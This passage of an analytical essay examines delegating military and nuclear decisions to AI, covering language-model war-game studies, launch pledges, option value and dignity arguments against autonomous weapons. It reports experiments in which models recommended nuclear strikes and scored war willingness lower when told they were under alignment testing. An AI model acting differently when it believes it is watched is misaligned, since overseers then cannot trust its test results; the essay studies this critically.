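Much of the gap between 95 percent and 2 percent arises because the first is a share of games and the second a share of decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, a game of 31 decisions would include it about 47 percent of the time. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the models and from Payne's game, in which hostility could build up over many turns and players in some scenarios were told that the opportunity would not come again. Even 2 percent per decision is a terrible rate for an irrevocable act, because a leader who faced one such decision a month would be more likely than not to use nuclear weapons within three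 years.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

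Other experiments found that wording could change the result greatly. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country already winning against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but specified the reasoning language, the model launched in 93 percent of runs with English reasoning and 37 percent with Japanese. Four other models launched almost every time in every language. These high rates are weak evidence of how a model would advise a real government, because the prompt included an instruction to win, left out any human consequences, and made launching a guaranteed victory. In a crisis game about Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models escalated more when the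 scenario emphasised coercion.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 recent models rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3 and every model's score dropped. An army could therefore get a reassuring test result from a system that would behave differently in use.

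Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that these games provide data about language models but little about how people behave in a crisis. They suggest that the models escalate because of what they were trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while their more cautious private discussions seldom reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can check it.

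None of the experiments shows that a system built for a military command would launch. Such a system would have different instructions, data and safeguards, and most of the studies have no human players for comparison. For the same reasons, restraint in these experiments is weak evidence that a military system would show restraint. Before delegating an irrevocable decision, a government would need strong evidence of how its system behaves in a real crisis, and tests whose outcome depends on a deadline, a language or one added sentence can't provide it.

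### Promises to keep launch in human hands

Governments have at least said that they won't delegate nuclear launch decisions to machines. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some version of this commitment: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Their list does not include Israel or North Korea. AI Frontiers notes that Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

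The pledges are useful, but they cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They still allow software to interpret the warning, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options. They also give other countries no way to check whether a government has kept its word.

AI Frontiers argues that governments would keep the launch decision in human hands even without a pledge, because political leaders do not surrender the most important choice of their lives. It also argues that armed forces have little need of AI's speed to use nuclear weapons, which are meant for large targets chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. This is good evidence that leaders do not want to hand over the decision to start a nuclear war. But Perimeter shows that they may still delegate part of the decision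 to retaliate if they fear being killed before they can make it.

Lack of time is a bigger problem for the pledges than ambition. AI Frontiers says that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten. Missiles fired from submarines near a coast have posed a similar problem for decades. A president with six minutes to decide has to rely on whatever the warning system shows her. She would still make the decision, as the pledges require, but she might have less chance than Petrov had to consider whether the warning was false.

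### How delegation could become permanent

Delegation could become hard to reverse even if no delegated decision ever starts a war. Weizenbaum warned that computers could become too embedded to remove, and his warning applies to armies in several ways.

People lose skills they stop using. If software selects targets for fifteen years, most of the officers who once chose them will have retired, and their successors will have learned to supervise software. Armed forces can sometimes recover a lost skill. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Selecting targets would be harder to relearn than navigation, which officers can practise on any clear night, because they can't easily practise judging real attacks in peacetime. An army that finds a fault in its software during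 a war also has no time to train people to take over from it.

An army also builds its forces around the speed of its systems. It buys drones by the thousand because it doesn't need a pilot for each, and plans operations on the assumption that the drones will react within seconds. To put a person back into every decision, the army would then need more staff, better communications and different plans, and until it had them it might be weaker than if it had never delegated.

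Rivalry between states also makes delegation harder to withdraw. Two countries may both prefer that people make these decisions, but neither wants to be the only one whose forces have to wait for a person. An agreement could solve this if each could verify that the other was complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, so states could not realistically enforce such an agreement. A treaty that only required human approval would avoid the need to predict a model's behaviour, but it would still be hard to verify because a software update could remove the approval step from a drone overnight without changing how the drone looks.

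Campaigners cite this prospect as a reason to act quickly. In a statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty urged governments to start negotiating a treaty "before these systems become entrenched in military practice". She is right about the timing, since a weapon is easier to ban when no army depends on it.

But military lock-in has rarely been total. Landmines, which the broad definition counts as autonomous weapons, were standard equipment in most armies until more than 150 states agreed to give them up under a 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Armies can give up a weapon they have relied on, but a state that fears attack may take it up again. An army's caution at the start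 should therefore depend on how hard it would be to change course later.

### What an open choice is worth

Two papers published in 1974 explain why a choice that can't be undone should face a stricter test. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A planner who will learn more later but simply compares today's expected benefits with today's expected costs will make irreversible choices too often, even if she has no particular dislike of risk. Her calculation leaves out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

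Suppose, using invented numbers, that an army can delegate now and gain 4 units of benefit immediately. Later it will find out whether delegation is good or bad. There is a 70 percent chance that delegation proves good and the army gains another 6 units, and a 30 percent chance that it proves bad and the army loses 20. If the army waits, it gains nothing now but can still delegate once it knows whether delegation is good.

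| Choice | Now | Later, if good (70%) | Later, if bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate, with no way back | 4 | 6 | −20 | 2.2 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Delegate, with a free way back | 4 | 6 | 0 | 8.2 |

Delegating irreversibly is worth 4 + 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 20 = 2.2. An army that asked only whether this was more than zero would go ahead. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, since the army will then delegate only if the news is good. Waiting is therefore better by 2, even though delegation will probably turn out well.

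If the army could reverse its decision without penalty, it should delegate at once. It would collect the 4, then either gain the 6 if things went well or withdraw before the loss if they went badly, for an expected total of 8.2. The example assumes that the army finds out in time to avoid the loss, which is a large assumption when the loss is a war.

In most real cases, an army can withdraw from delegation, but not for free. Suppose that withdrawing costs c, because the army has to retrain officers and rebuild units. Delegating is then worth 8.2 − 0.3c, which is more than waiting as long as c is below about 13. An army that wants the benefits of delegation should therefore spend money on keeping withdrawal cheap, for instance by continuing to train people to select targets while software does the work. A campaigner who wants to show that armies should wait has to argue that withdrawal would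 be very expensive.

Waiting avoids an expected loss of 6 (0.3 × 20). If the immediate benefit of delegating were larger than that, delegating would be better than waiting even if it could not be reversed. Option value is therefore a reason for caution, but it can't support an absolute ban because a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

### Waiting has irreversible costs as well

Someone who favours delegation can reply that waiting can cause deaths too. The 4 units might stand for civilians whom more accurate weapons would have saved in the meantime, and those people will stay dead whatever the army learns later. This is a fair objection to anyone who opposes delegation because death is permanent. The example does count these deaths, however, because waiting gives up the 4 units. Option value comes from being able to choose later, and anyone who also gives extra weight to the permanence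 of death must give the same weight to deaths caused by delegating and by waiting.

Losing a war to a faster enemy is a more serious risk of waiting, because it could remove the choice to delegate later. Suppose defeat would mean a loss of 20 and no later chance to delegate, and that delegating would remove the danger completely. Waiting then stops being the better choice once it carries more than about an 8 percent chance of defeat. A country that expects an invasion next year may reasonably think its risk is higher than that, but a country with no likely enemy can't. The assumption that delegating removes the danger is also very generous, since the enemy may delegate in response.

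Waiting also helps only if the army learns something. If it knew no more later than it does now, it would again face a 70 percent chance of gaining 6 and a 30 percent chance of losing 20, and would decline to delegate. Waiting would then be worth nothing, 2.2 less than delegating now. Even partial knowledge may not be enough. If trials reveal a bad system with probability q and never raise a false alarm about a good one, waiting is worth 6q − 1.8, which exceeds 2.2 only if q is greater than two-thirds.

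For some uses of autonomous weapons, trials could plausibly do this well. An army can test whether its software confuses farm tools with rifles by showing it thousands of examples of both, and it can watch how other countries' systems perform in their wars. But some faults will appear only in use, and an army learns more about those from a small deployment that it can end than from doing nothing. The simplest version of the 1974 argument assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone acts, so it leaves out what an army can learn from such a deployment.

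Trials are much less likely to show how two opposing systems would interact in a crisis. Neither army can obtain the other's software, real crises are rare, and the language-model experiments show how easily a simulated crisis can produce misleading results. Waiting might still give researchers time to develop better tests, or governments time to agree on limits, but neither is guaranteed.

The case against delegating nuclear launch holds even if waiting would teach the army nothing. If AI Frontiers is right that armed forces have little need of speed when they use nuclear weapons, the immediate benefit of delegating is close to zero. With a benefit of zero and the other numbers unchanged, delegating with no way back is worth −1.8, so the army should refuse. A loss of 20 is also far too small for a nuclear war. The strongest reason to delegate would be a fear, like the one that led to Perimeter,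 that an enemy could destroy the leadership before it could respond. A government can reduce that fear by protecting its missiles and commanders well enough to survive an attack, and can then take its time.

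## What is done to the person killed

The dignity argument, unlike irreversibility, requires a person to judge every attack. On this view, a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim even if the killing is lawful and the machine makes no mistake.

In a hypothetical case, two enemy fighters die an hour apart while crossing the same field. A drone fires the same type of missile at each. An officer watching a video feed orders the first strike. In the second, the drone's software matches the man to a stored description and fires without anyone's approval. Both men are lawful targets, both die instantly, and neither strike harms a bystander. A defender of the dignity argument thinks the second man suffers a wrong that the first does not.

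The drone itself can't be what wrongs him. A falling rock that kills a climber doesn't disrespect her, and a machine that understands nothing is no more capable of disrespect than the rock. If anyone wrongs the second fighter, it is the people who build the weapon or send it. A defender therefore has to say what these people owed him and failed to provide. Writers on dignity give four answers, often without separating them:

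- Somebody should have regarded him as a person.
- A match between sensor data and a stored description should not have settled whether he died.
- He should have had somebody to appeal to.
- Somebody should have judged that there was enough reason for the attack that killed him.

Familiar ways of killing in war give rise to some of these complaints but not others.

| Case | Nobody regards the victim as a person | A data match alone settles who dies | The victim can appeal to nobody | Nobody judges this attack |
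|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier steps on a landmine | Yes | Yes, crudely (weight on a plate) | Yes | Yes, only where to lay the mine |
| A cruise missile hits an occupied headquarters | Often | No | Yes | No |
| Artillery shells a grid square on a map | Often | No | Yes | No |
| A hateful soldier shoots an enemy fighter | Yes | No | No, though an appeal would probably fail | No |
| A precise autonomous weapon hunts fighters in a town for a day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
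| An autonomous weapon destroys an unmanned vehicle with nobody nearby | No victim | No victim | No victim | No victim |

### Regarding the enemy as a person

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), gives the fullest account of what it would mean to regard an enemy as a person. He starts from Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), which holds that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, we must aim at him "as a subject". The argument that Sparrow builds on this has four steps:

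1. People owe their enemies respect as persons, even while trying to kill them.
2. An attack is compatible with this respect only if it is part of a relationship between persons, in which the attacker acknowledges the facts that make the target a legitimate one.
3. When a machine selects the target, that relationship is missing, because nobody decides whether this person should live or die.
4. Killing by such a machine therefore fails to respect the enemy.

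A soldier who shoots a man for throwing grenades at him can satisfy the second step, because he is responding to what the man is doing.

Sparrow then casts doubt on his own third step. A robot that isn't a moral agent is a tool, so the relationship may hold between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know who is there, and someone who lays a mine can't know whom it will kill. If these people can stand in the right relationship to their victims, it is hard to see why a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can't.

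A defender of this objection could reply that mines and cruise missiles are disrespectful too, and Sparrow notes that people often feel uneasy about anonymous killing at long range. A defender can easily condemn mines, since most states have already renounced them. But anyone who condemns cruise missiles because the officer who launches them doesn't know the victims must also condemn most artillery and much aerial bombing. The objection would then apply to modern war in general, and a commander could no longer answer it by putting a person back in charge of the weapon.

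The hateful soldier is an even harder case. He thinks of his enemies as vermin and enjoys killing them, but he shoots only lawful targets. If victims are entitled to a respectful attitude from whoever kills them, he violates this as badly as any machine, and perhaps worse, since a machine has no contempt for anyone. Christof Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), accepts that some people lack any sense of what a life is worth, but replies that machines by their nature can never have it. But the hateful soldier's victim gains nothing from other soldiers being capable of respect.

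Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, raised a more general objection in a 2018 post on a blog run by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which does not endorse the posts. She distinguishes two ideas of dignity. The first, from Kant, is that human beings have unconditional worth because they can govern their own actions. Any weapon that kills a person destroys that ability, so this idea gives no reason to single out autonomous weapons. The second, which Jeremy Waldron developed from the history of noble rank, is that every human being has a high status and can expect the deference once reserved for aristocrats. Being killed by something of lower status might violate that dignity, but Pop says that being killed by an animal or a virus would then violate it too, which she finds implausible.

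The virus example is a weaker objection than it looks, because people choose to send weapons, whereas nobody sends an ordinary virus. That choice can be insulting even if the weapon itself can't insult anyone. In the same way, an army would insult parents by telling them of their son's death in an automated text message.

Sparrow ultimately compares sending a robot to kill with mutilating an enemy's corpse. Mutilation causes the dead man no pain, yet it is widely regarded as a war crime because it expresses contempt for his humanity. Custom partly determines what counts as mutilation, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is more fundamental than any custom. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill is similarly disrespectful, because most people already feel that it is. He can also answer the objection that a missile kills in the same way whether a helicopter crew or a robot fires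 it. If the robot is the commander's means of killing, then the means includes both the robot and the missile, and can be objectionable even if the missile alone isn't.

Sparrow admits that relying on custom makes the case against these weapons "much weaker than critics might prefer". Customs differ and change. If a generation grew up with autonomous weapons and came to find them no more insulting than artillery, the disrespect would disappear because governments had deployed the weapons in spite of it. Sparrow's argument is a good reason for a country to refuse such weapons if its people feel this revulsion, but no reason if they don't.

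### Reducing a person to data

The objection most popular with campaigners is that autonomous weapons reduce people to data. Heyns writes that algorithms literally reduce their targets to the "0's and 1's of the digital code". Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), say that the victim becomes "a data point in an automated killing machinery" that has no conception of what taking a life means. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls this "digital dehumanisation" and also applies the term outside war, wherever automated systems harm people by processing them as data.

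But soldiers also depend on data. The officer who ordered the first strike in the field saw a few grey pixels, and a radar operator sees a dot. Data can also save people, as when a sensor picks out a stretcher that a tired gunner would have missed. So the use of data can't be what wrongs the victim. A defender might say instead that the wrong is in making the decision depend only on the data, so that nothing outside the stored description can change it.

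The description sometimes leaves out facts that determine whether the person may legally be killed. Heyns points out that a person carrying a gun may be a hunter or a police officer, and Sparrow adds that in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A machine that kills such people has made an error, which is an objection to it without any appeal to dignity. If the target is a fighter who has not surrendered and is not badly wounded, the description may include everything the law treats as relevant. It can then leave out only reasons for sparing him that the law doesn't require anyone to consider, and a defender of the dignity argument has to explain why the fighter was entitled to have someone consider them.

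Two other cases show that reduction to data and lack of human judgement don't always go together. An army might load a particular commander's face into a drone, which finds and kills him a few minutes later. The drone works by matching data, but Heyns would probably not call it fully autonomous, because a person identified that commander as the target. Conversely, if an officer approves a list of names compiled by software without looking into any of them, data determines who dies even though a person approved each death. Digital dehumanisation is therefore a useful criticism of decision-support systems, but it doesn't distinguish them from autonomous weapons.

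Strangely, the complaint also implies that an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks wrongs their crews less than a weapon that recognises human beings. The tank-hunting weapon compares shapes and heat signatures with a stored description of the vehicle, so the three people inside don't appear in its data. This matters in practice because tanks, warships and aircraft, most of which have crews, are the targets that Sparrow thinks machines could learn to identify reliably, perhaps better than people do.

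### Having somebody to appeal to

Heyns says that people whom a machine targets can make no appeal, "futile or not", to the enemy's humanity. He thinks this deprives them of hope and changes how everyone experiences a world in which machines have this power. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded a campaign group for robot arms control with Sparrow and others, makes a related point about law in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He describes due process as the right to question a rule, and its application to one's own case, before human beings who can understand the argument.

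Due process makes sense in a courtroom, where the accused can speak. An enemy soldier asleep in a barracks has no right to a hearing before someone bombs it, and the victims of a cruise missile cannot appeal to anyone once it is on its way. Heyns concedes that most targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal, but replies that the hope of an appeal has never been completely excluded. Artillery fired from twenty kilometres away does completely exclude that hope for the people being shelled, and few people think that this alone makes artillery impermissible.

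The law gives enemies a limited right to appeal, because nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered. Sparrow considers whether engineers could make weapons that recognise a white flag or an electronic "surrender beacon". He thinks this might work for ships and vehicles but sees no easy way for a machine to tell a gravely wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. If engineers solved these problems, a machine would not attack soldiers who surrendered, but it still couldn't respond to a plea for mercy from someone it could lawfully kill.

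The complaint is more convincing where a machine would replace someone facing the victim. A driver who misses the stop sign at a military checkpoint can brake, raise his hands and shout that his wife is in labour. The soldier may not believe him but might still hesitate. An army that replaces the soldier with an autonomous gun takes this chance away. This is a good reason to keep such guns away from checkpoints, house searches and prisons, but not to object to autonomous missiles, because the people they hit could not have appealed to the crew of an ordinary missile either.

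### Judging that there is enough reason to kill

Asaro's main argument concerns who may decide that a killing is justified. In outline:

1. The law permits killing in war only under certain conditions.
2. Deciding whether a case meets those conditions requires interpretation and judgement.
3. Whoever has the authority to make that judgement must answer for it, so a commander can pass the authority only to another responsible person.
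4. A machine is not a responsible person.
5. A commander therefore may not pass this authority to a machine, however few errors it makes.

Asaro supports the second step with the ICRC's guidance on when a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to support one side against the other. A shopkeeper who fires at soldiers to defend his family from their unlawful attack doesn't meet the third condition. To see this, an observer has to understand what the shopkeeper is trying to do and what the soldiers were doing before he fired.

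A machine might one day classify such cases correctly. Asaro treats this as an empirical question, separate from whether a machine ought to decide at all. He holds that human judgement is part of justice itself, so a machine would not be an acceptable replacement however well it performed. If a machine became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, he would have it advise soldiers, who would still decide.

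A sceptic should question the third step. Someone who thinks justice consists in reaching the right results will say that a commander can answer for choosing a reliable machine, as a hospital answers for choosing a reliable ventilator. Asaro's reply relies largely on a comparison with courts. Heyns makes the same comparison and says we would not regard a computer's rulings as justice even if lawyers couldn't tell them from a human judge's. Many people would agree, but a sceptic about human judgement in war may well be a sceptic about it in court. Asaro also infers a ban from the fact that the law of war assumes human fighters. The inference is weak, because the law's drafters had no other kind to consider, and Asaro himself wants a new treaty to make the requirement explicit.

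Heyns reaches a similar conclusion from the right to life. He raised the issue in 2013, in a report to the UN Human Rights Council that called on states to suspend work on these weapons. Rosert and Sauer credit that report with first raising the objection that such weapons violate dignity however accurate they are. In his 2017 article he argues as follows:

1. Everyone, including an enemy fighter, has a right not to be killed arbitrarily.
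2. A killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether force is really necessary in the actual circumstances.
3. People who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance, on the basis of hypothetical situations.
4. Killings by such weapons are therefore arbitrary, even when the target is lawful.

The second step sets a stricter standard than the law of war. Heyns himself explains that a killing in war normally counts as arbitrary if it breaks that law, and that commanders may target whole categories of people without showing that each one is an immediate threat. His comparison with mandatory death sentences has the same weakness as the *Woodson* precedent, since a court examines an individual's conduct and an army usually doesn't. A machine that fires only at enemy fighters isn't arbitrary in the everyday sense either. It applies a reason people gave it, perhaps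 more consistently than a frightened soldier would. Heyns answers that consistency is no virtue in itself, because genocide is consistent too. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machine kills without a reason.

He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court objected partly because this would violate the dignity of the innocent people on board. The ruling shows that a court can put dignity before the number of lives saved, but not that victims are entitled to a human decision, because a human minister would have given the order. The court also said that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity.

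Heyns's argument is stronger if it requires less. People who launch an attack that is likely to kill someone owe whoever may die a human judgment, based on current information about the place and who is probably there, that there is enough reason for this attack. They don't have to know the victims' names or feel any respect for them. Heyns accepts something close to this. He says a person need not deliberate over every shot, and he would probably allow a weapon that enters a building and soon afterwards kills one commander whom a human has identified.

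This requirement deals with the hard cases better than the other three complaints do. It rules out the landmine, because the person who laid it could not know who would be there months later. It permits the cruise missile if somebody considered who was likely to be in the building. The hateful soldier satisfies it if he has checked that his target is lawful, although his victim gains only that somebody could have decided otherwise and will have to explain himself. An attack on an unmanned vehicle raises no issue of dignity unless people are nearby. If they are, someone must have judged that destroying the vehicle justifies the danger to them.

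Artillery is the most useful comparison. An officer who orders the shelling of a grid square has to assume that it may kill anyone there, so she must first ask who is there. Suppose she instead sends autonomous drones there with instructions to kill only people carrying rifles. If the square is open desert and holds an enemy company, shelling it would have been justified. Her judgement already covers everyone the drones might kill, so it is hard to see how the drones wrong the fighters. If the square contains a market, shelling it would have been a crime. The drones are acceptable only if their software can tell the fighters from the shoppers, and the officer has made no judgement about the people it will pick.

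This suggests that an autonomous attack meets the requirement if the commander could have justified attacking everyone the weapon might select, using only what she knew when she sent it. This test would allow many attacks of limited duration on ships at sea and on tanks in empty country, but it would forbid a day-long hunt through a town. Defenders of the requirement should admit that this is a drawback, because towns are also where a weapon that could reliably spare civilians would save the most lives.

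### Whether dignity should lead the case for a ban

Rosert and Sauer, two political scientists, want campaigners to put dignity first. Until then, campaigners had mostly argued that autonomous weapons can't tell civilians from fighters. A similar argument had worked against landmines and cluster bombs, which kill civilians long after a war ends. But better software could make the argument obsolete for autonomous weapons, and it implies that machines may kill soldiers freely as long as civilians are safe. Rosert and Sauer complain that the CCW's expert group listed ten guiding principles in 2018, of which five were about law and none mentioned dignity.

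In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argues against relying so heavily on the concept of dignity. She supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they violate dignity, but points out that people use the word in several different ways. They say that prisoners in a concentration camp lost their dignity, and also that nobody can take a human being's dignity away. Philosophers avoid the contradiction by distinguishing a dignity that everyone always has from other kinds that humiliation can damage. Campaigners rarely say which they mean. When researchers called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work on military AI, its president promised to avoid research "counter to human dignity". Sharkey observes that this could mean avoiding all military research, or only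 research on some weapons.

She describes Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, as the main critic of the argument. Birnbacher would reserve the word "dignity" for a short list of individual rights, including rights not to be severely humiliated, not to live in extreme suffering and not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate such rights by filling civilians with dread, especially if only one side has them and nobody can predict what they will do. But remotely piloted drones and missiles can cause the same dread, so the violation depends on how an army uses a weapon, not on whether a person selects the targets.

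Birnbacher is right about dread, because people in a village under constant surveillance by armed drones may not know whether pilots or software control the drones. But his objection doesn't apply to the requirement of human judgement, because that requirement doesn't depend on what the victims feel or know.

Rosert and Sauer reply to the charge that dignity is a vague concept by arguing that the law of war already relies on vague concepts, such as "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering". This only partly answers the charge. Lawyers argue about whether a part-time lookout is a civilian, but they agree that a baby is one. They also agree that torture and slavery violate dignity, but not that autonomous weapons do, and appealing to dignity can't settle that disagreement. Pop advises leaving dignity out of the debate until the people who use the word agree on what it means. Campaigners could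 do that and lose little, by saying directly that a person must judge each attack.

Sharkey thinks the most convincing case for a ban is that machines can't distinguish civilians from combatants or weigh proportionality, now or in the foreseeable future. Rosert and Sauer expect that kind of argument to stop holding as software improves. Sharkey's advice to combine several arguments is sensible, as long as campaigners remember which ones depend on how good the software is.

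### Whether the victim would care who decides

The bluntest objection is that the victim is just as dead, whoever or whatever made the decision. Rosert and Sauer answer that it matters to the person dying, because a death that nobody decided on is meaningless and arbitrary, and that it matters even more to the society that does the killing. A dying soldier seldom knows who selected him, so the first point can't be about his experience. But a person can be wronged without knowing it, as when a neighbour secretly reads his letters. Heyns adds that knowing they could die this way affects people's dignity while they are still alive.

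A better form of the objection is that potential victims would rather be safe than have a human decide whether to kill them. Sparrow discusses a claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Those drones had human pilots, but people might prefer autonomous weapons for the same reason. Sparrow replies that a choice between two threats is coerced, so it can't justify carrying out either. He is right, but a coerced choice can still show which threat people fear more. People who object to autonomous weapons on the villagers' behalf should take seriously the possibility that the villagers would choose them.

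A villager might sensibly prefer the machine because it is less likely to kill her, and still have a complaint if it does. Similarly, a defendant might prefer a judge who decides by tossing a coin to one who convicts nearly everybody, because the coin gives her a better chance, but the judge who tosses it still denies her something he owes her. The villager's preference does show that she considers the complaint less serious than a higher risk of death, and defenders of the dignity argument have no obvious authority to overrule her.

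Rosert and Sauer argue that soldiers have the same complaint. According to Sharkey, Birnbacher doubts this because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. But conscripts often can't opt out, and a soldier who accepts the risk of dying doesn't accept every means of killing him. Otherwise the ban on poison gas would make no sense. The requirement that somebody judge the attack therefore covers combatants too, but it gives them little protection, because the legal test is only whether they are fighters who have not surrendered and are not out of action. Once a commander has established this about a column of troops in the desert, letting software choose when to fire deprives them of very little.

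A civilian killed incidentally in an attack has a much stronger complaint. Proportionality requires somebody to weigh the danger to her against the military gain from that particular attack. This requirement is not met if a weapon fires at a target in her street without anyone having weighed the two.

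## What is lost when no person decides

Delegation also affects the people who do the killing and the society they act for. The conscience argument is about these effects and has three parts: a person can show mercy to an enemy he may lawfully kill, can refuse an unlawful order, and has to live with having killed.

Mercy helps a particular enemy soldier, while refusal mostly protects civilians and prisoners. The soldier who kills bears the weight of having done so, and that helps other people only if it makes him or his country slower to kill again.

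### The naked soldier

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts by soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, didn't fire at a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because such a man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer who had led hundreds of men into attacks, watched an Austrian light a cigarette and couldn't bring himself to shoot one man standing alone. Walzer calls such an enemy the "naked soldier". The law permits killing him, since he hasn't surrendered and isn't wounded, and he may be fighting again within hours.

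Mercy was not reliable even in these stories. Graves handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the bather. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers only scared off a German who had wandered into view at sunrise, and their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

Engineers could probably build a weapon that spares naked soldiers. They could add a rule against firing at undressed men, and current image-recognition models might recognise a man clutching his trousers without a rule for that case. Such a weapon would treat bathers more consistently than Graves and his sergeant did. If all that matters is how many naked soldiers survive, it could do better than people.

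But the machine would not be showing mercy, although the bather has no reason to mind the difference. Someone shows mercy when he could rightly harm a person but holds back for that person's sake, because of something he sees in the person's situation. A machine that follows the rule is only carrying out instructions. The people who wrote the rule may have been merciful, but towards a category of people, perhaps years earlier.

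Programmed mercy also differs in practice because an army has to approve it, whereas the soldiers in Walzer's examples didn't ask permission. A commander deciding in advance whether to spare bathers will think of the sergeant's complaint at Anzio, and worry that an enemy who learns the rule will send soldiers forward disguised as bathers. Sparing one bather in three at random would make the rule harder to exploit, but chance would then decide who lived. Soldiers still show mercy in war partly because nobody has to authorise it and the enemy can't count on it.

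The law does not entitle the bather to mercy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who says that the law of war requires respect based on objective criteria, not love or mercy. Losing mercy is a real loss, but nobody could demand it, so it is a weak reason to accept more deaths among civilians, who can demand protection.

### How often soldiers hold back

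How much mercy is lost when machines replace soldiers depends on how often soldiers spare people. The best-known evidence that soldiers often hold back comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that only 15 to 25 percent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a typical action, and attributed this partly to a deep reluctance to kill. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, relied heavily on these figures in *On Killing*. Saxon cites Grossman's claim that most people have an intense resistance to killing.

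Marshall's figures are not trustworthy. He said they came from group interviews with hundreds of infantry companies. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no such statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied him did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the same war, and found little sign that their men had failed to shoot. Marshall's defenders say he was reporting an experienced observer's impression, which may be true. Even an accurate figure would not measure mercy, since a soldier may also hold fire because he is terrified, can't see a target or doesn't want to reveal his position.

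Marshall also claimed that more than half of American infantrymen fired their weapons in Korea, after the army had changed its training. If he was right, the conscience argument would be weaker, because armies could train soldiers out of the reluctance it depends on.

Individual accounts show that restraint happens, but not how often. Saxon gives two from the nineteenth century. At Fredericksburg in 1862, Confederate troops repulsed a Union attack but did not counter-attack, and one of their officers later explained that they had no appetite for more bloodshed. This example is doubtful, because the many Union guns on the heights across the river could also have deterred them. A better example comes from the Prussian siege of Paris in 1871, when angry civilians confronted soldiers whose orders allowed them to shoot as a last resort. Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff, a young officer, did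 not want to give the order to fire, so he went out and hit people with the flat of his sabre.

### Whether the killer's reasons matter

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue that something is missing even when a machine attacks exactly the people a good soldier would. They imagine a racist who joins the army in order to kill people he hates, and a sociopath whom moral reasons don't move. Both obey every rule of war, but most people would still be uneasy about an army that chose to send them. The philosophers explain this unease by saying that soldiers should kill only for the right reasons. They think a machine can't do that, because acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that machines lack.

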